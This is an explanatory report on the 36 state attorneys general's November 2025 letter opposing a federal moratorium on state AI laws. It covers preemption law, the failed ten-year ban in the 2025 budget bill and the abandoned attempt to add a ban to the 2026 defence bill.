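# The letter of 36 attorneys general against a federal ban on state AI laws

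## Attorneys general, preemption and the defence bill

On 25 November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to the leaders of Congress to oppose a federal ban on state laws about artificial intelligence (AI). The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), a nonpartisan body to which they all belong, sent the letter on their behalf. Press reports had suggested that lawmakers might add the ban to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The signers asked Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the bill, as JURIST reported in *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Congress passed the bill in December without the ban.

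### The office of attorney general

Every state has an attorney general, as do the District of Columbia and five territories (American Samoa, Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands), for a total of 56. They advise state agencies and legislatures, represent the state in court, bring civil suits in its name, handle criminal appeals and propose legislation, according to NAAG's *What Attorneys General Do*. Their client is the state and its public, so a resident can send the office a complaint but cannot hire it as a lawyer. The US attorney general, who heads the federal Department of Justice, is not a member of NAAG.

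By NAAG's count, voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, the District of Columbia, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. Governors appoint the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Wyoming and the other three territories. Maine's legislature chooses by secret ballot, and Tennessee's Supreme Court appoints the state's attorney general. MultiState, a government-relations firm, notes that an elected attorney general answers to the voters and can follow an independent agenda, while an appointed one answers to whoever made the appointment. Most attorneys general can therefore contradict a governor, or a president of their own party, without risking dismissal by either.

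The power most at stake in the fight over AI is consumer-protection law, the state statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices that lawyers often shorten to UDAP. These statutes are generally applicable, meaning they bind businesses at large rather than singling out a technology, so an attorney general can use one against the maker of a chatbot without waiting for a law on chatbots.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc* (1992) shows how the office uses such a statute. In 1987 NAAG adopted guidelines explaining how existing state laws applied to airline advertising. In February 1988 seven attorneys general sent the major airlines a memorandum saying that many carriers were still failing to disclose all surcharges in their advertisements, which broke the seven states' laws on deceptive trade practices. They called the memorandum advisory and hoped that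 the airlines would stop without a long court fight. That November the Texas office sent formal notices of intent to sue. The threat was serious because Texas law exposed repeat offenders to civil penalties and to suits by customers for triple damages. Texas had not yet sued when the airlines went to federal court with a preemption argument, which they eventually won.

### NAAG and its joint letters

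Attorneys general have worked together since 1907, when several of them met in St Louis to discuss antitrust action against the Standard Oil Company. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) grew out of that meeting and had no staff of its own until 1971. It trains lawyers from the state offices and helps coordinate multistate investigations, in which several attorneys general pursue one company together, but it does not sue anyone itself. Each party also has its own association of attorneys general, as Ballotpedia's *National Association of Attorneys General* notes, so a letter sent through NAAG is a sign that attorneys general from both parties support it.

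The rules of the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) are designed to ensure bipartisan support. Toth (2018), then its executive director, explains in *The National Association of Attorneys General* that a "sign-on letter" needs a sponsor from each party before it can circulate among the members. It becomes association policy only if at least 36 of them sign. NAAG's current guidance requires four attorneys general, from different parties, to initiate any policy action.

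*State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection*, by former assistant attorneys general now at the law firm Kelley Drye, describes how the letters are produced. One or more state offices, rather than NAAG, draft the text and make any revisions. NAAG arranges the discussion calls and collects signatures. If a bipartisan group of 36 or more attorneys general agrees, the letter can go out on NAAG letterhead.

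The November letter had 36 signers, the minimum for it to go out as the association's position. With fewer, the same people could still have sent it as a group. Requiring nearly two-thirds of the membership presumably also gives the more hesitant signers some influence over the wording. The letter has no legal force. It is a request from officials whom members of Congress know and who will have to live with whatever Congress decides.

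### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires judges in every state to follow it over any conflicting state law. It is the basis for the doctrine of preemption, under which federal law displaces state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, sets out the forms preemption takes.

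In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it overrides certain state laws. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier".

Field preemption is implied. Courts find it when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that they conclude Congress left the states no room, even for rules that agree with the federal ones. Pennsylvania lost its registration scheme for foreigners on this ground in 1941.

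Conflict preemption, which is also implied, covers state laws that people cannot obey without breaking federal law. In the Supreme Court's hypothetical example, federal law bans the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state bans the sale of those with less than 8%, so no avocado can lawfully be sold there. Conflict preemption also covers state laws that obstruct Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Court blocked a claim that Honda had been negligent in building a car without a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints.

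Congress had passed no general statute on AI by 2025. State AI laws therefore had little federal law to conflict with, and no federal scheme was thorough enough to occupy the field. Opponents who wanted to override all the state laws needed express preemption, which required Congress to pass a provision explicitly displacing them.

Those words can cover state laws that do not mention the regulated industry. In the airline case, the Supreme Court ruled against Texas by five votes to three. The state's consumer-protection statute did not mention airlines, but the Court held that enforcing it against fare advertising was "related to" fares. A savings clause lists or describes the state laws that a federal statute leaves standing. An older one was still in force and expressly preserved state remedies, but it did not protect the guidelines. Three years later, the Court held that passengers could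 sue American Airlines for breaking its own contract over frequent-flyer credits but could not use the Illinois consumer-fraud statute against it.

The federal Department of Transportation kept its power over deceptive airline advertising, but the attorneys general have never thought this an adequate substitute for state enforcement. In August 2022, 38 of them asked Congress to let states enforce consumer-protection law against airlines. The following March, the Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023) still described this as generally requiring a change in the statute.

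General laws sometimes survive preemption. In 2015 the Supreme Court let state antitrust claims proceed against natural gas pipelines, although federal law occupies part of that field, because the antitrust law applied to all businesses and was not aimed at gas companies. Judges have also sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but it is doubtful how much that would help against an express ban. Adkins and colleagues report that the Supreme Court suggested in 2016 that the presumption does not apply to express preemption, and that lower courts have since disagreed on this.

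A federal ban on "AI laws" could affect more than statutes with AI in the title. It also raises the question of whether an attorney general could still bring an ordinary deception case when the product is an AI system. The signers of the November letter argued that a ban would prevent them from enforcing existing laws and states from making new ones, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*.

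### Floor, ceiling and moratorium

The arguments over AI depend on how much state law Congress chooses to displace. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states require more, while a ceiling forbids them to do so. A moratorium bans states from passing or enforcing laws on a subject for a set period, with or without accompanying federal rules.

In a hypothetical case, a state requires every chatbot to tell its users that they are talking to a machine, at the start of a conversation and again every half hour. Congress is considering a weaker rule that would require only the notice at the start.

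| What Congress enacts | The state's half-hourly reminder | What the company owes users in that state |
|---|---|---|
| The one-notice rule as a floor | Stays in force | A notice at the start and every half hour |
| The one-notice rule as a ceiling | Falls | A notice at the start only |
| A moratorium with no federal rule | The state cannot enforce it until the moratorium ends | No notice at all, unless some other law requires one |

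Drafters have stock phrases for the first two. To make a floor, they add a savings clause that lets states set requirements "more stringent" than the federal ones, as Congress did for hazardous waste. To make a ceiling, they forbid state requirements that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court applies the second phrase even when a company could easily obey both laws. A company that showed the reminder every half hour would comply with both, but the state's rule would still be preempted.

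A moratorium can leave users with less protection than either federal standard would. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption as the idea that Congress should override state laws "with national-level standards", but a bare moratorium overrides them without supplying a standard. The best-known example is the ten-year ban in section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 budget bill. The Senate struck out the ban on 1 July 2025, and *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) starts from that decision.

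A bare moratorium also comes close to exceeding Congress's constitutional power, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. Under Supreme Court precedent, a preemption clause is therefore valid only if it is best read as giving private parties a right or restricting them. The airline statute's wording appears to address the states, but the statute meets this test because in substance it gives airlines a federal right to set fares free of state rules. Defenders of a moratorium on AI laws would presumably have to argue that it gives AI companies a similar right.

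### How Congress makes the defence bill

A ban on state AI laws has no obvious connection with the armed forces, but attaching it to the annual defence bill could improve its chances of passing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the NDAA notes that the bill for fiscal year 2025 was the 64th consecutive annual one, and that members use it to carry legislation from other committees partly because it is so reliably enacted. The *Washington Examiner*, in *IVF, China, and housing*, described negotiators receiving the usual rush of late requests, some unrelated to national security.

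Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the defence bill. The bill enacted in December 2025 ran to 1,259 pages. Besides its military provisions, it restricted American investment in sensitive Chinese technology and gave trained local police new powers against drones.

Several accounts of the letter wrongly describe the defence bill as a funding bill. The Illinois Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025) calls it "a military funding proposal", and the Morristown Minute's *36 AGs Warn Congress Against Ban on State AI Protections* calls it "a federal military funding bill". The bill authorises spending ($883.7 billion for fiscal year 2025), but separate appropriations acts provide the money. It is called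 "must-pass" because of its authority over the armed forces and because Congress has habitually passed it for six decades.

The House and Senate Armed Services committees usually start by drafting separate versions of the bill, with the Senate committee working mostly in closed session. Each chamber then debates and amends its version, sometimes considering more than a hundred amendments. Since both chambers must approve identical text, a conference committee drawn mainly from the two Armed Services committees settles the differences. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process explains that members can debate the result but cannot amend it. A member who objects to one provision must therefore accept it or vote against the whole defence bill.

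In 2025 the House passed its version in September and the Senate in October, but they did not set up a conference committee. An even smaller group, the leaders of the two Armed Services committees, negotiated the final text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). These four, two Republicans and two Democrats, first met to work through the differences on 18 November, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Top Republican Says Compromise Defense Policy Bill Out Next Week* (2025). They released their agreement on 8 December as an amendment to an unrelated bill. The House approved it 312–112 two days later, the Senate agreed without changes 77–20 on 17 December, and President Trump signed it the next day.

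The attorneys general sent their letter, dated 25 November, a week after the four leaders first met and 13 days before the bill's text came out. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House committee, had already told Bloomberg Government that the negotiators were "very close" to resolving everything and could finish by Thanksgiving, 27 November (*Defense Policy Bill on Track for House Vote in December*, 2025).

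## The ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill

The first federal attempt to override state AI laws became public on 11 May 2025, when Republican staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released the committee's part of the budget bill. The text would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI for ten years, as IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* reported. The committee took up the text two days later in a session that lasted more than 26 hours. Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, moved to delete the ban and lost by 29 votes to 24.

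The full House passed the bill on 22 May. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, an advocacy group's attack on Republican candidates in the 2026 elections, counts all 215 Republicans who backed the bill as votes for the ban. They voted for it as one item in a package of tax and spending cuts, so the committee vote on Pallone's amendment is better evidence of support for the ban itself.

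### What the House text covered

Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. Under subsection (c), for ten years "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" its own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". The ban also covered cities and counties, and it applied to laws already in force. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but nobody could have enforced them until 2035.

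The ban's scope depended on how the bill defined two terms. An AI system was "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that ran even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any computational process, including one that used ordinary statistics and no AI, whose score, classification or recommendation would "materially influence or replace human decision making". A landlord's formula for ranking prospective tenants would fit that description, so a state law requiring landlords to explain the ranking would regulate an automated decision system. Alvarez (2025) argued in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that the terms could apply to virtually any computational tool.

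It is unclear whether the ban covered data centres. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned the committee in May 2025 that the ban would undercut state control over where companies build them and on what terms. Center for American Progress Action agrees, pointing to the words "hardware" and "utility" in the bill and to an exception for laws that streamline zoning and permits. The exception is decent evidence, since software rarely needs zoning approval. "Utility" is weaker evidence, because when listed with "tool" it more naturally means a utility program than a power company.

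### How the exceptions worked

A state defending one of its laws could have argued either that the law did not regulate AI or that an exception covered it. One exception protected any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty. That would have helped prosecutors but not an attorney general bringing a civil suit, which is how attorneys general usually enforce consumer-protection law.

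The other exception had three conditions. The law's main purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI or otherwise speeding its adoption. It could not impose substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, data handling or civil liability, unless federal law imposed them or they came from a "generally applicable law" that treated non-AI products with "comparable functions" the same way. Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI and comparable non-AI products.

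The second condition separated general laws from AI-specific ones by whether they treated AI products the same as comparable non-AI products. If a company falsely advertised that licensed therapists review its chatbot's answers, a state's deceptive-practices statute would apply just as it would to the same lie about an ordinary self-help program, so the statute would meet the condition. A law requiring only chatbots to remind users every half hour that they are machines would not. The condition is harder to apply when a product has no obvious non-AI equivalent, such as a chatbot sold as a companion.

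The drafting was also a problem because the House joined the three conditions with "and". On a literal reading, a law had to meet all three, including the one about promoting AI, which is not the main purpose of any ordinary consumer-protection statute. A court might well have rejected this reading because it would have left the words about generally applicable laws with almost no effect. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from the R Street Institute, a think tank, took the more favorable view that general laws against deception could still apply.

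Attorneys general had reason to be nervous about relying on that. Texas had lost the airline case even though its consumer-protection statute never mentioned airlines. However, the federal airline statute used the phrase "related to", which is broader than the House ban's "regulating". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, raised a similar concern in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). Kak thought it reasonable to read the exceptions as sparing California's privacy rules, but warned that courts might not because the ban was so sweeping.

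### The letter of May 2025

On 16 May, two days after the committee finished its work and six days before the House vote, 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the ban. The attorneys general of Colorado, New Hampshire, Tennessee and Vermont, two Republicans and two Democrats, led the effort. The November letter, with 36 signers, was a short follow-up.

Their main objection was that the bill removed state rules without replacing them with a federal scheme. The committee's text supports this objection. It funded the government's own computers and banned state enforcement, but it did not require AI companies to do anything for the people who used their products.

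The signers left room for Congress to act on AI. They accepted a federal role in national security and recalled a June 2023 request by attorneys general to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. The agency had asked for comments on how to hold AI systems accountable. Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and 22 other attorneys general replied that federal policy should be based on risk, with transparency, reliable testing and government oversight of high-risk uses, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Federal Agency to Prioritize Transparent, Risk-Based Approach* (2023).

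The attorneys general also wanted concurrent enforcement power. If Congress set national rules for AI, a federal regulator and a state attorney general could each sue companies for breaking them. States have no such power over deceptive airline fare advertising. With concurrent power, states could enforce the federal rules even if they were barred from setting stricter ones. The May letter therefore left room to negotiate over national rules, but the House bill proposed none.

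Twenty-three attorneys general signed the 2023 comment, and 40 signed the May letter. They evidently found it easier to agree on keeping their powers than on what AI regulation should require.

Supporters of the ban said companies could not reasonably follow a different set of AI rules in every state. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025). Business groups quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* said the cost would fall hardest on startups and help China catch up. White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks agreed, and the measure was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

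### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Republicans had put the ban in a budget reconciliation bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd rule lets senators object to "extraneous" provisions in these bills, meaning those without a real connection to federal taxing or spending. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule. A nationwide ban on enforcing state laws looked unlikely to comply, and even Moreno doubted that it would.

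Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it. His committee's version, released on 5 June, linked the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which gives states grants for internet infrastructure. BEAD already had $42.45 billion. The bill would add $500 million that states could spend on AI infrastructure, but to get a share, a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explained that the link to federal spending made a favourable ruling more likely.

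The parliamentarian cleared the provision on the weekend of 21 June. By then its drafters were calling the ban a "temporary pause" and had reserved $25 million for negotiating bulk discounts on AI infrastructure. Axios (2025) reported that this money helped the provision win clearance by giving parts of the section a small budgetary effect that Congress's budget office could score.

Senators then disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million, so any state could decline that money and keep its laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said it put all $42.45 billion at risk. The parliamentarian reopened her review and again approved the provision, but only if the condition applied to the new money alone, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz declared the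 matter settled, but he and Cantwell were still arguing about it on 30 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

The bill's wording gave Cantwell a good argument. The last version, in the Congressional Record (2025), let the department "deobligate grant funds awarded" to a state that took any of the new money and then enforced a forbidden law. Deobligating means taking back money the government has already committed, and the phrase did not limit the penalty to the new grants. Cruz's office had said in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* that the older funds were safe because the government had already obligated them. Being obligated would protect those funds from a condition on new grants, but not from a power to take grants back. Cruz was right that the choice was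 voluntary, since a state could refuse all the new money and remain free to enforce its laws. But accepting even a small share could have put a much larger grant in danger.

In the legal memo *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) agreed that the text probably affected all the BEAD money and identified a second problem. The Byrd rule allowed the ban only as a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. Yet the ban's key sentence was a flat prohibition on enforcement, much like the one in the airline statute, which courts had let airlines use to block state action. An AI company could presumably have done the same, by suing first or by raising the ban as a defence. Arnold and Bullock argued that a right for companies that were not party to the grant could not be a condition of it. An attorney general who enforced a state AI law would therefore have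 risked having a judge throw out the case, as well as losing a grant.

### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the ban because it threatened state laws protecting children and performers. On 29 June she announced a deal with Cruz. Under it, states taking the new money would suspend enforcement for five years instead of ten, and could still enforce rules to "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", as Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) reported.

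The amendment replaced the "and" in the exceptions with "or", so a general law no longer had to promote AI to qualify. It also named examples of general laws, including those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But these laws could apply to AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden". A company sued for deception could have argued about that burden before the court considered the deception claim. The Senate text also lacked the House's exception for criminal penalties.

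| State law | House text, all states | Five-year compromise, states taking the money |
|---|---|---|
| A general deception statute, used against a chatbot's maker | Probably survives if it treats comparable non-AI products alike | Survives unless the burden on AI is "undue or disproportionate" |
| A rule that chatbots alone must remind users they are machines | Falls | Falls |
| A criminal ban on AI-made images of child sexual abuse | Survives | Uncertain: the state must show that it counts as a general law and passes the burden test |
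| A civil ban on AI voice cloning | Falls | Uncertain, for the same reasons |

The last row was awkward for Blackburn. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that the deal's new language was meant partly to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. But the amendment listed voice and likeness laws only as examples of generally applicable law, so Tennessee might still have had to persuade a judge that a statute aimed partly at AI tools belonged in that category.

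Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said the provision could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own on child safety and online privacy. The attorneys general had made a similar argument in their May letter. She was also under pressure from many others. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* counts legislators from all 50 states and 17 Republican governors among the opponents, along with the 40 attorneys general. On the Senate floor, Blackburn listed governors, state legislators and then attorneys general among the people the compromise had failed to protect. She had made her deal with Cruz six weeks after the attorneys general's letter, so the letter alone had not been enough to make her reject a ban.

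### The 99–1 vote

The Senate removed the ban after four in the morning on Tuesday 1 July, during an all-night session of votes on amendments. Cruz told the Senate that President Trump had called the compromise "terrific" and that it would have passed easily if the other side had not backed out. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt, without a recorded vote, Blackburn's motion to delete the whole section. Blackburn asked for a roll call, and the motion passed 99–1, with Cruz voting for it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against.

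Blackburn was the amendment's lead sponsor and Cantwell her co-sponsor, though accounts differ. The Congressional Record lists amendment 2814 as Blackburn's, "for herself and Ms. Cantwell", and shows Blackburn calling it up. Cantwell described herself as a co-sponsor in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Cantwell's state, credits her alone in *Attorneys general in Washington and Idaho object to latest attempt*. Inside Privacy says Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, also offered it.

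The amendment's operative text was "Strike section 40012." Section 40012 was the Senate's successor to the House's section 43201. Deleting the entire section also removed the $500 million.

Opposition to a ban was much weaker than the margin suggests. Once Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and endorsed the deletion, supporters of the ban had little reason to vote no. Alvarez, who opposed the ban, concluded that it had failed because its drafters had contorted it to fit the budget rules, not because nearly every senator objected to overriding state AI laws. Cruz promised to bring the idea back. Outside a budget bill, it would not have to satisfy the Byrd rule, but it would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democrats.

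## The attempt to put a ban into the defence bill

On 17 November 2025, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were considering putting a ban on state AI laws into the defence bill. Both chambers had already passed their versions of the bill, and neither version overrode state AI laws, according to *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, which MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI safety laws. By then the most direct way to add a ban was through the private talks on the final text between the four leaders of the Armed Services committees.

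### From Scalise's plan to the final text

Democrats objected before anyone had released any text. Late that Monday, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a member of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the idea "a poison pill" and added "we will block it" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*).

President Trump endorsed the plan on Tuesday evening. In a post quoted at length in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), he demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". During the summer fight, Trump had let Cruz relay his support. In *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, Duball thought that Trump's open advocacy might persuade Republicans who had opposed the idea earlier to support it.

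A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on Wednesday, giving opponents a second measure to fight. By Thursday, members of the Armed Services committees were telling reporters they doubted the ban would get into the bill. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican on the House committee, said "I think that's going to be out", according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, said he had not been focusing on it.

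Mike Rogers, Wicker's counterpart in the House, told Politico more bluntly, "I'm going to be opposed to that." The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* repeated the remark at the end of the week. By that Friday, the White House had shelved the draft order. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025), Republicans in Congress had asked Trump to hold it back while they looked for a bill to attach the ban to.

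The following Monday, 24 November, Semafor's *Congress prepares to release defense policy bill text* (2025) listed the AI language among the provisions negotiators still had not agreed on. The attorneys general sent their letter the next day.

Congress then left for Thanksgiving. On 1 December, three days before Rogers planned to release the bill, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, told reporters that the ban "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet" (S&P Global, 2025). Two weeks earlier, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, had predicted that party leaders would probably have to settle the issue.

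On Tuesday 2 December, Scalise conceded to reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", but said Republicans were "still looking at other places". Disputes over fertility treatment, housing and investment in China then held up the rest of the bill for several days. The Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025) reported that the text was released on the night of Sunday 7 December, while the Congressional Research Service gives the date as 8 December. The released text contained no ban. On Monday morning Trump announced that he would sign a "ONE RULE" executive order that week, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*.

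### The unpublished drafts

Nobody published an agreed text of the ban, so its opponents were arguing against the version described in press reports. Two days after Scalise gave up on adding the ban to the defence bill, Broadband Breakfast still could not establish what the provision would have contained (*Scalise*, 2025).

Reporters disagreed about what kind of ban it was. The Washington Examiner described a ban on new state laws, while Quinlan described a ban on enforcing state laws. California's law on the most advanced AI models, due to take effect on 1 January 2026, would have survived a ban on new laws but not a ban on enforcement. A ban that simply ordered state legislatures to pass no new laws would also have conflicted with the constitutional rule that Congress may not command them. Belanger reported that the ban would last ten years, the figure in the House's budget bill, but no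 published text from November set a length.

On 20 November, Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* reported "a flurry of proposals", all still changing, that ranged from limited preemption to language mirroring California's new law. A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal said some proposals would have replaced the states' efforts with a narrow set of federal standards.

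The California law requires the largest developers to publish how they apply safety standards, file summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and report safety incidents. A federal law imposing these duties could have displaced only the state laws that covered the same subjects, or every state AI law. The broader version would have overridden, for example, a state's rule that chatbots must remind users they are machines, even though the federal law would not have covered that subject. Axios did not report which version the drafters had in mind.

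In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025), who had co-written the summer's memo on the Byrd rule, proposed that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the accompanying federal policy. For example, a federal law on transparency and whistleblowers at frontier developers would override only the sections of California's statute on those subjects and leave state rules on self-driving cars in place.

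BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, reports that an unnamed source told TechCrunch negotiators were trying to narrow the ban so that states might keep their authority over child safety and transparency. Under that version, California could have kept its transparency law, which another draft would have turned into a federal one.

Most opponents attacked the broadest version of the ban. In a letter of 26 November published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, 81 House Democrats condemned "a sweeping moratorium" on enforcement. That phrase would not have fitted some of the drafts Axios heard about, but the sponsors could have corrected it at any time by releasing their text. The public had seen only the text from the summer.

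### Who pushed and who resisted

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Scalise and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the drive and were chiefly targeting rules in New York and California. Ted Cruz joined Scalise in showing draft language around the Capitol, according to Adams's *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (2025), which cited Axios. Cruz told reporters only that the president was "pressing forward".

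Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would override state rules. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed Leading the Future, a political committee that had raised more than $100 million. In late November the committee began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws. Nathan Leamer, who ran its advocacy arm, told TechCrunch that the group would support preemption without any new federal consumer protections for AI, because existing laws on fraud and product liability could deal with the harms. His argument works only if attorneys general and injured customers could still use those laws against AI companies, which would have depended on the wording of a provision that nobody outside the talks could read.

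Belanger cites a Forbes account of a $150 million lobbying war between Leading the Future and ARI, which gets money from donors concerned with AI safety.

Many of the opponents were Republicans. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the revived ban, as did Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) also names Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy as opponents. Reason, a libertarian magazine, favoured preemption, so it had no motive to exaggerate the resistance. Trump's endorsement may have moved Sanders a little. When the Daily Signal asked about the ban's return, her office praised Trump's leadership on AI and promised to work with his administration, without repeating her objection.

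Opponents sent at least six letters in eight days:

| Date | Senders | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | More than 250 organisations, among them parents' groups and unions | Party leaders in both chambers and the four Armed Services leaders |
| 20 November | Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren | Senate Democrats |
| 24 November | 280 state legislators from 43 states | Members of both chambers |
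| 25 November | 36 attorneys general | Leaders of Congress |
| 26 November | 81 House Democrats | Party leaders in both chambers |
| 26 November | The association of state chief information officers | Congress |

The advocacy group Demand Progress organised the first letter and announced it in *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). The organisations warned that a ban would leave Americans unable to hold AI companies accountable when their algorithms harmed people, including children. The letter itself, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), is addressed to Rogers, Wicker, Reed and Adam Smith, the four people who were writing the final bill.

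The state legislators were the most plainly bipartisan group after the attorneys general. In *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, MacKenzie counts 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, which adds up to 280, not the 290 in the headline. MeriTalk quotes the legislators' objection that a ban would "abruptly cut off active democratic debate in statehouses".

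Matsui and her colleagues wrote that the sponsors were trying to revive a rejected idea while avoiding public debate and the committees. They also pointed out that Anthropic had endorsed California's law, OpenAI had said it was pleased with the path the state had created, and Meta had called the law "a positive step". NASCIO (2025), the association of the chief information officers who run the states' computer systems, told Congress that preempting the states before a federal framework existed would put safety, privacy and equity at risk.

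Markey and Warren (2025) made the strongest request, asking Senate Democrats to vote against the entire defence bill if it contained the ban. They reminded them that "Democrats have direct control" over the outcome. In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any such language in the bill.

### Why the ban failed

Scalise blamed the choice of bill. PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025), citing The Hill, gives his fullest explanation, that preemption is "a bill that you have to build a separate coalition on". This explanation is incomplete, since members attach unrelated measures to the defence bill every year when enough people agree on them. Scalise came close to admitting that his side had not built the coalition it needed.

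John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, told the Washington Examiner that the ban was "controversial" and that "both sides are kind of dug in" (*Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*). He said the White House was working with members of both chambers on something that "preserves states' rights". So on the day Scalise gave up, the ban's supporters were still looking for a version that could pass.

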